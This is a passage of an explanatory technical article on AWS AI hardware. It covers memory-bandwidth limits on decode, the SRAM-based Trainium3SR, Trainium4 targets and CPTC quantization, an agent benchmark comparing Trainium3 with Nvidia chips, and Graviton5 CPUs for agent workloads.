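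Memory matters so much because an accelerator has to read billions of a language model's parameters again for every token it generates. It can do the calculations far faster than it can fetch the numbers it needs for them.

### Prefill and decode

A model answers a prompt in two phases. Suppose an engineer gives an agent 100,000 tokens of code and asks why a test fails. The first phase, *prefill*, deals with those 100,000 tokens:

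1. The server turns every token into a list of numbers.
2. Each of Ergo's 64 layers processes the tokens in large groups. This is possible because the server already has the whole text.
3. Each layer saves the tokens' keys and values in the KV cache.
4. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one. This is the first token of the answer.

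The second phase, *decode*, produces the rest of the answer:

1. The server sends the newest token through the 64 layers.
2. In each layer, attention compares that token with the keys in the cache. The router then picks eight experts to process it.
3. The layer adds the token's own key and value to the cache.
4. The server picks the next token and goes back to step 1.

An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 999 rounds of decode, and each round must wait for the previous one to produce its token. Verdict describes prefill as parallel and heavy on computation, and decode as serial and lighter.

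### Why memory sets the pace

For each token, the chip multiplies every active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 110 billion operations for Ergo's 55 billion active parameters. A Trainium3 can do about 2.5 quadrillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so the arithmetic for one token would take about 44 microseconds (millionths of a second).

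Fetching the parameters takes much longer. They are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Each Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes of HBM and a reading speed, or bandwidth, of 4.9 terabytes per second. At one byte per parameter, the chip has to read 55 gigabytes for each token, which takes about 11 milliseconds, roughly 250 times as long as the arithmetic. The chip's arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99 percent of the time, so making them twice as fast would hardly help the engineer.

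Unlike decode, prefill can use each fetch from memory for many tokens. The engineer's 100,000 tokens need 100,000 times as much arithmetic as one token, which takes a single chip 4.4 seconds. Together the tokens use practically every expert, so the chip needs all 1.1 trillion parameters, but reading them once takes only 0.22 seconds. (One Trainium3 couldn't hold all of Ergo, but the proportions are similar when several chips share the work.) The chip's arithmetic speed therefore limits prefill, while its memory bandwidth limits decode.

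Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium* reports that AWS found its training chip to be good at prefill. That is because prefill, like training, runs large amounts of known text through the model at once.

### How fast could Ergo go?

Bandwidth puts a simple limit on decode for one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

One Trainium3 can read 4,900 gigabytes per second, which at 55 gigabytes per token works out to about 89 tokens per second. Generating Amazon's 2,200 tokens per second would require reading 2,200 × 55 gigabytes, or 121 terabytes, per second, about as much as 25 Trainium3 chips can read together.

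This is only a rough estimate, partly because the server also has to read the KV cache in every round. By 郑's figures for Ergo, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up about 3.3 gigabytes, which lowers the limit on one Trainium3 from 89 tokens per second to 84. The cache for a million tokens would take up about 34 gigabytes and lower the limit to 55.

Storing parameters in fewer bits can speed up text generation. AWS says Trainium3 can load parameters in a 4-bit format at twice the effective rate. If Ergo's routed experts took half a byte per parameter and everything else took one byte, generating each token would require reading 38 gigabytes, and the limit would rise to about 129 tokens per second.

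The server can also use *speculative decoding*, in which a small, fast model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one round, much like a very short prefill. The server keeps the proposed tokens up to the first wrong one. If the small model proposes four tokens and each round yields three correct tokens on average, the server needs only about 733 rounds per second to generate 2,200 tokens per second.

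With a conventional model, this would cut the necessary bandwidth to about a third. A mixture of experts gains less, because the five tokens in each round (the newest one and the four guesses) may go to different experts. If Ergo's routers chose experts at random, the server would read about 180 gigabytes per round, or 60 gigabytes for each token it keeps, slightly more than it would read without guessing. Neighboring tokens probably share some experts, so the real result should be better. Fewer rounds also mean fewer delays between chips. Amazon doesn't appear to have said whether its 2,200 figure relies on this technique.

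### Why not just add more Trainium3 chips?

At one byte per parameter, Ergo needs at least eight Trainium3 chips to fit in memory. A full UltraServer connects 144 chips, and AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) gives their combined bandwidth as 706 terabytes per second. Dividing that by 55 gigabytes gives a limit of almost 13,000 tokens per second for one user, far above what Amazon reports even for Trainium3SR.

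The limit is unrealistic because the chips have to communicate. Engineers can divide a model among them in two main ways, and both have a drawback.

They can give every chip a slice of each layer. All the chips read their slices at the same time, so their bandwidths add up. But the chips have to combine their results before continuing, normally once after attention and once after the feed-forward network. At 2,200 tokens per second without guessing, each token has 455 microseconds to get through 64 layers, or about 7 microseconds per layer. Both exchanges have to fit into that time, along with all the reading and arithmetic.

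NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* repeats Amazon's figure of up to 2.5 terabytes per second for each chip's links, which is plenty for such small messages. But every exchange also has a fixed delay, however little data it carries. Adding chips reduces the reading time but not this delay, so at some point the user gains almost nothing from more chips.

The other way is to give each chip several complete layers and pass the token from one chip to the next. This requires far fewer exchanges, but only one chip at a time works on a given user's token, so the chips' bandwidths don't add up for that user. Eight Trainium3 chips in a line would have the same limit of 89 tokens per second as a single chip with enough memory for the model. While one chip works on the engineer's token, the other seven can work on other users' tokens, which is good for AWS but doesn't make the engineer's answer arrive sooner.

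Faster memory in each chip helps both arrangements. If every chip in the line could read its layers at 121 terabytes per second, the line could approach 2,200 tokens per second without slicing any layer. If engineers do slice the layers, they need fewer slices to reach the same speed.

### What SRAM does differently

HBM stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor controlled by one transistor. This compact design lets a stack hold a lot of data. But the stack is outside the processor, so its data has to reach it through a limited number of connections.

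SRAM normally uses six transistors for each bit. It takes up much more space, but engineers can build it into the processor, beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. Many small blocks of SRAM can then deliver data at the same time over very short wires.

Trainium3 already has eight cores, each with up to 32 megabytes of SRAM according to NAND Research, for a total of up to 256 megabytes. Its HBM is more than 500 times as large. The SRAM is useful for holding data that the chip is currently using, but keeping all of Ergo there at one byte per parameter would take about 4,300 Trainium3 chips.

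Amazon therefore designed Trainium3SR with SRAM as its main feature. Dotson explains that Trainium3 handles prefill and the new chip takes over for decode. He compares getting data from memory elsewhere on the circuit board to walking down the street for the mail, and SRAM to a mailbox on the house. The comparison is good, but he goes too far when he adds that the data doesn't have to move. The chip still has to bring the parameters from the SRAM to the arithmetic circuits in every round, although they travel a much shorter distance over many more wires.

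Between the two phases, the new chip needs access to the KV cache that Trainium3 has built. For the engineer's code, the cache is 3.3 gigabytes. A link carrying 50 gigabytes per second would copy it in about 0.07 seconds, and the server could shorten the wait by sending each layer's data as soon as it was ready.

An agent makes this harder because it switches between the phases with every tool call. When the model calls a tool to run a test, decode stops. The test results come back as new text for prefill, and attention has to relate that text to everything the model has written so far. Trainium3 therefore has to get the keys and values from the decode chip or calculate them again.

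Xie and colleagues describe Trainium3SR as SRAM-based hardware for low-latency decode. They told SemiAnalysis subscribers about the system in early October, and they say Amazon has yet to disclose some of its details.

The cost depends largely on the number of SRAM chips in a system. If Amazon keeps all 626 gigabytes of Ergo's smallest official version in SRAM, the system needs 626 chips with one gigabyte each, or 63 chips with ten. Amazon could use fewer chips if it kept some of the data in Trainium3's HBM, but HBM is slower, so part of every round would take longer.

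### What Amazon's speeds leave out

Turbo mode is 5.5 times as fast as Trainium3 alone if both of Amazon's figures describe similar conditions. The lower figure is believable because it corresponds to 22 terabytes per second, which five Trainium3 chips could supply in theory and a larger group could supply easily. Dotson says models of similar capacity generally run at less than half that speed, but doesn't name any.

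The 2,200 is also plausible for a system with enough SRAM, but it is a peak, and Amazon doesn't seem to have given the conditions, such as the length of the prompt. With a million tokens in the cache, the same speed would require 197 terabytes per second instead of 121. A result from a short prompt could therefore greatly overstate the speed for an agent that has been working on a large program for hours.

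Information about energy use is also incomplete. Dotson describes the system as more power-efficient, which makes sense for each parameter the chip reads, since moving data a shorter distance takes less energy. But the system also contains extra chips that use power while they wait for work. AWS was more specific when it introduced Trainium3 servers, claiming over five times as many output tokens per megawatt as Trainium2, "at similar latency per user". A similar figure for Trainium3SR would let customers see whether the extra speed requires extra energy.

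Customers in the limited preview can measure the speed themselves by counting tokens, but they can't see how many other people share the system, which may be the most important missing number.

### Speed for one user or output per dollar

A server usually *batches* requests, collecting the newest token from each of many users and sending them through the model together. Users who need the same parameters share a single fetch, so the server generates more tokens per round. But each round takes longer, so each user waits longer for their next token. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) calls this the fundamental tradeoff in inference.

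The table applies this to Ergo on a hypothetical system with 121 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The calculation assumes one byte per parameter and random routing, and it ignores the cache and the delays between chips.

| Users at once | Data per round | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 GB | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 316 GB | 383 | 3,830 |
| 100 | 1,058 GB | 114 | 11,400 |

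With 100 users, the system produces about five times as much text as with one, so each token costs about a fifth as much, but each user gets text at only a nineteenth of the speed. Each user's speed drops especially sharply between one user and ten, because the users' tokens mostly need different experts and the server has to fetch nearly all of those experts separately. With 100 users, the server is already reading almost every expert, so a few more users add little work.

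The same hardware could therefore run at 2,200 tokens per second or at 114, depending on how AWS shared it. A system with more bandwidth could serve several people at the higher speed, and Amazon may well have built one, but the two speeds it gives for Ergo aren't enough to tell.

Turbo mode has no price yet. At Ergo's normal price of $3 per million output tokens, a system generating 2,200 tokens per second for a single customer would bring in about $24 an hour from output, which is very little for a large group of accelerators. AWS will presumably have to charge more for Turbo, serve many customers at once, or both.

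Large batches are difficult to fit in SRAM because every user needs a separate cache. A hundred engineers with 100,000 tokens each would need about 330 gigabytes of cache on top of the model. That is a little over two Trainium3 chips' worth of HBM, but a huge amount of SRAM. An SRAM system therefore works best for a small number of users who will pay for speed, and ordinary accelerators remain the better choice for cheap bulk work.

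Andrew Feldman, who runs the chipmaker Cerebras, said in IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*, "If you want slow inference, there will be cheaper ways to go." He named coding and agents as the work where speed matters.

### How much faster would an agent be?

Faster generation helps agents, which aren't limited to human reading speed and often can't start one step until the model has finished the last. It also shortens the wait for an answer, because many models write out long reasoning first. If Ergo writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning about the failing test, the engineer waits 50 seconds at 400 tokens per second and 9 seconds at 2,200. Someone reading the output as it appears gains little from the extra speed, because nobody can read even 400 tokens per second.

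The model writes 5.5 times as fast in Turbo mode as on Trainium3 alone, but an agent's whole task speeds up less than that. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and in each one it writes 1,000 tokens and then spends three seconds running a test. The writing takes 125 seconds on Trainium3 alone and 23 seconds in Turbo mode. The tests take 150 seconds either way. The total falls from 275 seconds to 173, so the agent finishes about 1.6 times as fast.

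Prefill time also stays the same, because prefill still runs on Trainium3. Chen and colleagues replayed real coding-agent sessions on Trainium3 and found it very competitive on total delay, but saw room for improvement in the time to the first token, which depends largely on prefill. Trainium3SR might still shorten that wait somewhat, since a Trainium3 that no longer has to do decode can start on the next prompt sooner.

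Turbo mode should therefore help most when an agent writes a lot, uses tools that respond quickly, and has someone waiting for the result. A company whose agents review old contracts overnight has little reason to pay extra for it.

### Cerebras, Groq and Amazon's own chip

AWS had planned to split the work this way using another company's chip. On March 13, 2026, Amazon and Cerebras announced a Bedrock service in which Trainium would do prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 system would do decode, and they expected to launch it within a couple of months. AWS was the first cloud provider to sign up for the combination and also planned to run open models and its own Nova models on Cerebras hardware later in the year, according to Verdict.

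In that design, Trainium calculates the KV cache and sends it to the Cerebras chip over EFA, Amazon's fast network between servers. Cerebras promised thousands of output tokens per second, compared with hundreds on GPUs, so Amazon's 2,200 for Ergo is in the range Cerebras advertised. Cerebras also promised a fivefold gain in the volume of high-speed tokens, while Amazon's 5.5 is the gain in one model's speed from adding the second chip.

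Chipmakers normally print many chips on a silicon wafer and cut them apart, but Cerebras makes a single chip from almost the whole wafer. The current one has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, so 15 of them could hold the 626-gigabyte version of Ergo, with a little left for caches. Data can travel across the wafer without going through a cable or a circuit board, which avoids many of the delays between chips. Cerebras says its system has thousands of times the memory bandwidth of the fastest GPU. That seems right, but the comparison favors Cerebras because one wafer has room for dozens of GPU chips.

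Groq, whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025, started with chips of ordinary size. Its first chip had only 230 megabytes of SRAM, so the same version of Ergo would need about 2,700 of them. Groq handles the communication problem with software that schedules each data transfer in advance, so chips don't have to stop and check whether data has arrived. Small chips are easier to make and replace than a wafer-sized one, but a large model needs many of them and the links to connect them. The license allows Nvidia to combine Groq's approach with HBM-equipped GPUs, which would handle prefill, much as Amazon combines its two chips.

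Trainium3SR is probably closer to Groq's approach because it uses multiple separate SRAM chips, but how close depends on the size of the chips and the links between them.

Any system with separate hardware for the two phases has to keep both parts busy. Suppose AWS installs enough of each chip for customers who send ten tokens for every one they receive. If they start sending 100, the SRAM chips will run out of work while prompts wait for Trainium3. IEEE ComSoc reports that the split is ideal for large, stable workloads, but that most customers have a changing mix, which still runs better with both phases on the same chips. AWS and Cerebras planned to support both arrangements for this reason.

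A cloud provider can smooth out some of the changes in the mix of work by combining many customers' requests, and limiting Trainium3SR to one model in a restricted preview makes that mix easier to predict. AWS doesn't appear to have explained how it will divide the work between its own SRAM chip and Cerebras's.

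## How do Trainium3 and Trainium4 compare with Nvidia's chips?

In an outside test with coding agents, Trainium3 produced about twice as much output per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But the GB300's successor, Vera Rubin, did better than Trainium3. Trainium4's specifications should be close to Vera Rubin's, but AWS customers can already rent Vera Rubin, while Trainium4 won't be available until the second half of 2027.

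### Three generations of Trainium

AWS opened Trainium2 to customers in December 2024 and Trainium3 a year later. The table labels AWS's specifications for hardware on sale "shipped" and its expectations for a future chip "targeted". None of the figures is an independent measurement. AWS gives its Trainium4 targets as multiples of Trainium3's figures, and the table converts them into ordinary units. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second, and FP8 and FP4 are 8-bit and 4-bit number formats.

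| | Trainium2 (shipped) | Trainium3 (shipped) | Trainium4 (targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 compute per chip | 1.3 petaflops | 2.52 petaflops | No current figure |
| FP4 compute per chip | No separate FP4 mode | 2.52 petaflops | About 25 petaflops |
| Memory per chip | 96 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 24.5 TB/s |
| Most chips in one linked system | 64 | 144 | 1,152 |

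Amazon's headline figure for Trainium3, 4.4 times the compute of the previous generation, was for whole systems. A full Trainium3 system has 363 petaflops, against 83 for Trainium2, mainly because it has more than twice as many chips, though each chip is also 1.9 times as fast.

### What does "ten times" refer to?

AWS now aims for a single Trainium4 chip to deliver ten times the FP4 compute of a Trainium3 chip, up from an earlier target of at least six times, according to Garman's remarks in Haranas.

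The format matters because Trainium3 does FP4 arithmetic no faster than FP8, which makes a large FP4 speedup easier to reach. The 2025 goals were six times the compute in FP4 but only three times in FP8, according to BestHub's *Trainium3 UltraServers Deliver 4.4× Faster AI Training and 40% Better Energy Efficiency*. AWS doesn't appear to have updated the FP8 goal. If the ratio between the two formats stays the same, a company that works in FP8 will get about five times the compute. Storing a model's weights in 4 bits isn't enough to get the full tenfold increase, because a chip generally reaches its FP4 speed only when both numbers in each multiplication have 4 bits.

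The biggest Trainium4 system will have eight times as many chips as the biggest Trainium3 system, so its FP4 compute should be 80 times as high. But customers will presumably pay for the extra chips, so the tenfold increase per chip is the better guide to value.

Compute is also the wrong measure for some work, such as decode, which is limited by memory bandwidth. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on their memory and the links between them as well as on arithmetic. Memory bandwidth should rise fivefold, which would raise Ergo's maximum speed for one user on one chip from about 89 tokens per second to 445.

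Garman also said Trainium4 will be twice as power-efficient. If he meant FP4 operations per watt, a chip with ten times the compute would draw five times the power, and a data center with a fixed power supply would get only twice the compute by switching. He may have meant another measure, but for a company short of electricity, the efficiency gain could matter more than the tenfold increase in compute per chip.

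### How AI agents helped with the design

智东西 reports that AI agents were one of the main reasons AWS could raise the target from six to ten. AWS had a group of agents redesign a circuit that is important for training, with the goal of reducing its energy use. The agents ran hundreds of experiments in parallel. Formal methods checked that each design still did the circuit's job, then standard chip design software simulated its speed and power use. The agents used the results to choose what to try next. They improved the circuit's energy efficiency by 30 percent in under a week, and AWS says such work used to take months.

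This is a good task for agents because a computer can check every attempt. The formal check rejects wrong designs, and the simulator scores the rest. There is no similar test for deciding what kind of chip customers will want in 2027.

The 30 percent can't account for the whole increase. Even if power were the chip's only limit and this circuit used all of it, 30 percent more work per watt would raise the multiple only from six to 7.8. AWS mentions dozens of other changes, including hardware for *microscaling*, in which a small group of numbers shares one scale factor. Some chips need extra software steps to convert numbers to that form, but Trainium4 does it in a dedicated circuit.

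Garman said the performance AWS is "seeing" is higher than it projected. AWS doesn't appear to have said whether those results come from tests of early chips or from simulations. A finished chip can run hotter or slower than its simulation predicted.

### How CPTC keeps accuracy with fewer bits

Storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the data the chip has to read by three quarters, but every weight must be rounded to one of 16 values. Trainium4 has a new method, Computed Permutation Trellis Coding (CPTC), for reducing the error from this rounding.

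For example, 2 bits allow only four values. If these are evenly spaced at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the weights 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and −1.3 are rounded to 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, with an average error of 0.2. Most weights in a real model are close to zero, so it helps to put the allowed values closer together there. If the allowed values are −1.2, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.2, the same weights are rounded to 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −1.2, and the average error falls to 0.075.

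CPTC goes further by rounding up to 256 numbers together. AWS's coverage doesn't give the full recipe, but trellis coding in general makes the values allowed for one number depend on the choices made for earlier ones. Here is a version with only 1 bit per number:

1. There are two pairs of values, A (−1.5 and 0.5) and B (−0.5 and 1.5). The first number uses pair A.
2. A bit of 0 picks the lower value of the pair and means the next number uses A. A bit of 1 picks the higher value and means the next number uses B.
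3. To store 0.4, 1.4 and −0.4, the encoder writes 1, 1, 0. The chip reads this back as 0.5, 1.5 and −0.5, so each number is off by 0.1.

Ordinary 1-bit rounding has only two possible values. If those were −0.8 and 0.8, the same three numbers would be off by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. These three numbers happen to suit the trellis, so the gain here is larger than usual. The encoder also needs more computation, because it may have to use a worse match for one number to get a better one for the next.

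AWS gives an "effective precision" of 78 percent for evenly spaced 4-bit values, 84 percent for unevenly spaced ones and 98 percent for CPTC. Diamant (2026), in *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI*, describes the 98 percent as a share of the theoretical limit. That fits a standard formula for numbers that follow a bell curve:

effective bits = ½ log₂(variance / mean squared error).

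When such numbers are rounded one at a time, the best 16 values leave a mean squared error of 0.0095 times the variance. By the formula, this corresponds to 3.36 bits, or 84 percent of 4, which matches AWS's figure. CPTC's 98 percent would correspond to 3.92 bits, with less than half the squared error. The 98 percent figure doesn't mean that the model's answers are 98 percent as good.

How much customers gain from CPTC depends on how many bits they use. Good conventional methods already lose little quality at 4 bits, so CPTC may not visibly improve quality there. At 3 bits, CPTC would carry about 2.9 effective bits if it came equally close to the limit, slightly below the 3.1 of evenly spaced 4-bit values. This supports AWS's claim that customers could drop to 3 bits and keep similar quality. The chip would then read a quarter less data, which would raise the bandwidth limit on speed by a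 third.

AWS also used CPTC to shrink the KV cache by a factor of 3.54 with almost no loss of quality. If the original cache used 16 bits per number, the compressed one uses about 4.5, so a server that already keeps its cache in 8 bits would save less than half. The chip can encode the weights once in advance, but it has to encode new numbers as the cache grows. Trainium4 decodes in hardware with almost no effect on the arithmetic circuits, but AWS doesn't appear to have said how much overhead the encoding adds.

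### How the chips connect

Trainium chips within one system communicate over NeuronLink, AWS's own connection. AWS plans to double NeuronLink's bandwidth for Trainium4, from 2.5 to 5 terabytes per second per chip. Nvidia's equivalent, NVLink, connects 72 GPUs in each GB300 or Vera Rubin system. AWS connects separate systems over an ordinary data center network, which is slower but reaches much further. Converge Digest reports that AWS can join up to a million Trainium chips this way.

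A system of 1,152 chips can hold a very large model, but its parts fail more often than in a smaller system. If each chip failed once every five years on average, one would fail about every 38 hours. AWS says it has built spare capacity into Trainium4's components so that long training runs can continue.

In 2025, Amazon said it was designing Trainium4 to support NVLink Fusion, a version of NVLink that Nvidia licenses for other companies' chips. AWS could then put GPU and Trainium servers in the same type of rack, called MGX, and use much of the same equipment for both. NVLink Fusion wouldn't let Trainium run programs written for Nvidia's chips. At the 2026 conference, AWS gave its bandwidth target for NeuronLink, and it is unclear whether the first Trainium4 systems will use NVLink Fusion.

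### What did the outside test find?

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a set of public inference benchmarks. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced the part that replays sessions of real coding agents. Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on November 25, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026).

The first set of sessions came from 393 recordings of Claude Code that users had shared. The median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. All the chips ran GLM-5.2/5.3, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, in FP4 with the vLLM software. SemiAnalysis compared how many tokens each chip processed per dollar at various response speeds. It estimated that a very large cloud company pays $1.05 an hour to own and run a Trainium3 and $2.31 for a GB300.

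The last column below removes the price difference by multiplying Trainium3's lead by 1.05/2.31.

| Tokens per second for each user | Trainium3's tokens per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Trainium3's tokens per chip (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| About 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| About 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| About 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

Trainium3's lead therefore comes almost entirely from its price. The calculation also explains why the headline of EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives a much smaller lead than 2.28 times. The 4 percent is presumably the lead per chip at 250 tokens per second.

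Near equality per chip is still impressive, because by Nvidia's specifications the GB300 has about six times Trainium3's FP4 compute and 1.6 times its bandwidth. The AgentX workload favors Trainium3. More than 95 percent of the input tokens are already in the cache, so a typical request has only about 7,000 new ones to process and makes little use of the GB300's extra compute. SemiAnalysis also credits the way Amazon spreads a model's experts over many chips. In separate tests of individual hardware functions, Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 can use its full memory bandwidth even for small transfers, which Nvidia's GPUs can't. That should help with a mixture of experts, where the chip reads many separate pieces of the model.

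Nvidia's GB300 had a shorter delay before the first token. At peak performance, 90 percent of requests received their first token within 1.8 seconds on the GB300 and within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3. At 250 tokens per second, a 444-token answer takes only 1.8 seconds to write, so for short answers this delay can matter more than writing speed. Work with long new prompts, such as reading a stack of contracts once, would probably also suit the GB300 better than the AgentX workload does.

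SemiAnalysis calls the Trainium3 results an "official preview" that may change. AWS engineers helped the firm understand the hardware and validate the tests of individual functions. SemiAnalysis sells research on these chips, including a model of the accelerator market, and needs good relations with chipmakers. But it also covers Nvidia, AMD and Google, and subscribers would have little reason to pay for figures that favored one chipmaker. It publishes the benchmark's code, so others can check its work.

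The prices are harder to check, and they aren't what customers pay. AWS decides how much of the saving to pass on. If it charged the same hourly price for both chips, Trainium3's advantage for the customer would be at most 4 percent.

### The software gap

Most AI researchers write their programs in PyTorch, a free toolkit, and run them on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. CUDA is almost twenty years old, so researchers can usually find ready-made code for whatever they want to try.

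Trainium has had much less of this. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) explains that the gap matters less for inference, because a company may run the same model for months, which makes it worthwhile to tune the software. Anthropic already answers customers' requests with Trainium2 and Trainium3. Researchers who train experimental models change the design constantly, and each change may need an operation that Trainium's software doesn't support. Until recently, they also had to rewrite their training programs to use Trainium.

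AWS now has a version of PyTorch that runs directly on Trainium. In theory, moving most programs to it takes little more than replacing the word "cuda" with "neuron". Chen and Patel tried it for a couple of weeks and liked it, and preferred AWS's tool for finding slow code to Nvidia's. But they also ran into bugs, and judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

Agents may also help close this gap. AWS trains models to write faster Trainium code by having them try many versions and scoring each on speed. Neuron Explorer, AWS's performance tool, also shows them why one version was faster than another.

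Amazon cites Odyssey, a startup that builds simulated worlds, as proof that training on Trainium3 works well. Odyssey reached 80 percent of the chip's theoretical peak, while 40 to 50 percent is considered good. This is a strong result for the software, but it comes from one customer with one kind of model. A chip with twice the theoretical peak would also match Trainium3's speed here while running at only 40 percent of that peak.

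### Vera Rubin, the harder comparison

AWS's P7 servers with Vera Rubin suit customers whose software depends on CUDA, and Garman said many like to keep their GPUs next to the data and applications they already have on AWS.

Estimates of how much better Vera Rubin is than earlier Nvidia systems vary enormously:

- Garman said AWS's Vera Rubin systems are 2.5 times as good at inference as its GB300 systems, and nearly twice as good at training.
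- In July, Nvidia claimed about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its Grace Blackwell system, as Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, reported.
- In August, Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, gave Nvidia's own measurement of up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt for coding agents.

These figures could all be accurate because they measure different things. The figure of 30 is a maximum, and probably comes from a speed at which a GB300 can serve very few users at once. Garman's figure of 2.5 is more cautious, and his company also sells access to Nvidia's chips.

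In AgentX, Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 performed better per dollar than every accelerator except Vera Rubin. According to Faisal, Nvidia's own results on the same site show Vera Rubin producing 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. Vera Rubin also costs much more, at $3.61 per chip-hour according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*. The price difference and the tokens-per-dollar ratio together imply that Vera Rubin's output per chip is about 11 times Trainium3's.

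Trainium4 should be much closer to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said in January 2026 that each Vera Rubin GPU would have 288 gigabytes of memory, the same as Trainium4's target, and about 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth, slightly below Trainium4's 24.5. Nvidia also listed 50 petaflops for FP4 inference, twice Trainium4's 25.

Price will probably decide between Trainium4 and Vera Rubin again. If Trainium4 processes five times as many tokens per chip as Trainium3, in line with its increase in bandwidth, it must cost AWS less than about $1.59 an hour to beat Vera Rubin's current result. If it processes ten times as many, the limit rises to $3.18. AWS hasn't given a price, and Nvidia has until the second half of 2027 to improve Vera Rubin's software or release a successor.

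## What do Graviton5 and Nitro v7 do for agents?

Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs run the model behind an agent. The model can only write text, so when a coding agent runs a test, the test has to run on an ordinary processor (a CPU). Graviton5 is AWS's newest CPU. Nitro is separate hardware and software that connects AWS's servers to networks and storage and isolates customers' programs from each other.

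### How much processor work does an agent cause?

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The work might divide like this:

| Step | Hardware |
|---|---|
| The model reads the complaint and decides to search for the payment code | Accelerator |
| A search program goes through 20,000 files | Processor |
| The model picks a suspicious function and writes a database query | Accelerator |
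| The database finds the orders with two charges | Processor |
| The model writes a fix | Accelerator |
| A compiler builds the program and runs its tests | Processor |
| A browser opens the checkout page and places a trial order | Processor |
| The model reads the results and writes a summary | Accelerator |

A chatbot answering a question needs very little of this processor work. AWS's *Now available*, the June announcement that opened Graviton5 servers to all customers, cites agents as a reason demand for CPUs is growing rapidly.

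A rough calculation shows how many processors a group of accelerators might need. Suppose 100 agents are using the model at any moment, each at the 400 tokens per second that Amazon reports for Ergo on Trainium3. In each step, an agent writes 1,000 tokens and then runs a three-second test on four processor cores. (A core is a part of a CPU that can run a program independently.) The agents finish writing 40 times per second, so the number of busy cores is

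40 × 3 seconds × 4 cores = 480.

That is two and a half Graviton5 chips. Another 120 agents are running tests at any moment, and all 220 need memory for their files and programs, even while they wait for the model. At 8 gigabytes each, they need 1,760 gigabytes, slightly less than two and a half of the largest general-purpose Graviton5 servers have. If each agent needed 16 gigabytes, AWS would need five servers for the same number of busy cores.

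If new accelerators generated five times as many tokens in total, the same kind of work would need 2,400 cores. With fewer cores, agents would queue to run their tests and some accelerators would sit idle. Turbo mode raises the need for processors only if it increases total output, because a faster answer for one user doesn't by itself mean more tests. The number of cores needed also depends on which tools the agents use, since an agent that spends three seconds waiting for a website to reply hardly uses a processor.

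AWS says Meta is deploying tens of millions of Graviton cores for its work on agents, which is evidence of demand. Even 20 million cores would require more than 100,000 Graviton5 chips.

### What is new in Graviton5?

Graviton5 has 192 cores and is made with a 3-nanometer process. Techzine's *AWS deploys Graviton5 for memory-intensive workloads* cites a report that the cores follow Arm's Neoverse V3 design and share about 180 megabytes of L3 cache, fast memory on the chip for data that programs use often. The cache is five times as large as Graviton4's, but Graviton5 also has about twice as many cores, so the cache per core is 2.6 times as large, according to Amazon.

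Graviton5's main memory runs at 8,800 million transfers per second, against 5,600 million for Graviton4. AWS also says signals between cores take up to 33 percent less time. This should help large programs that use many cores together, but it matters less for hundreds of small, independent tests.

AWS's claim of up to 25 percent more performance is a comparison with Graviton4 servers. The figure is up to 35 percent for web applications and up to 30 percent for databases. Several customers measured gains against Graviton4 too:

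- The database company ClickHouse got 36 percent more performance without changing its code.
- Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, got 36 percent more throughput per core in a six-month comparison on live work.
- Airbnb saw improvements of up to 20 percent on its search service.

Honeycomb's result is the most convincing of the three because the test was long and used real traffic. But Amazon chose which customers to quote, and none of them was testing an agent. If an agent's three-second tests ran 25 percent faster, each would take 2.4 seconds. The 50-step task from the Turbo mode example would then take 245 seconds on Trainium3 instead of 275.

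Graviton4 is an easier baseline to beat than a current rival from Intel or AMD, whose chips use the x86 instruction set. Airbnb also reported gains of up to 25 percent over "other system architectures of the same generation", which presumably means x86. According to Amazon (2026), DeSantis said in September that the vast majority of AWS workloads run faster and more cheaply on Graviton. He runs the chip business, so customers should test his claim on their own programs by renting both kinds of server for an afternoon.

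Switching to Graviton isn't always simple, because software compiled for x86 generally must be recompiled for Arm. AWS has a tool that automates much of this for Java programs. An agent fixing software that will run on x86 servers should still test it on x86, even if Graviton is cheaper. Xie and colleagues think Amazon could sell Graviton chips to other companies.

### Which servers did AWS add?

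Graviton5 was a year old by the 2026 conference, and AWS had already built general-purpose and high-memory servers around it. At the conference, AWS added C9gn, a server type for work that moves a lot of data over the network, and described two other types that are still to come.

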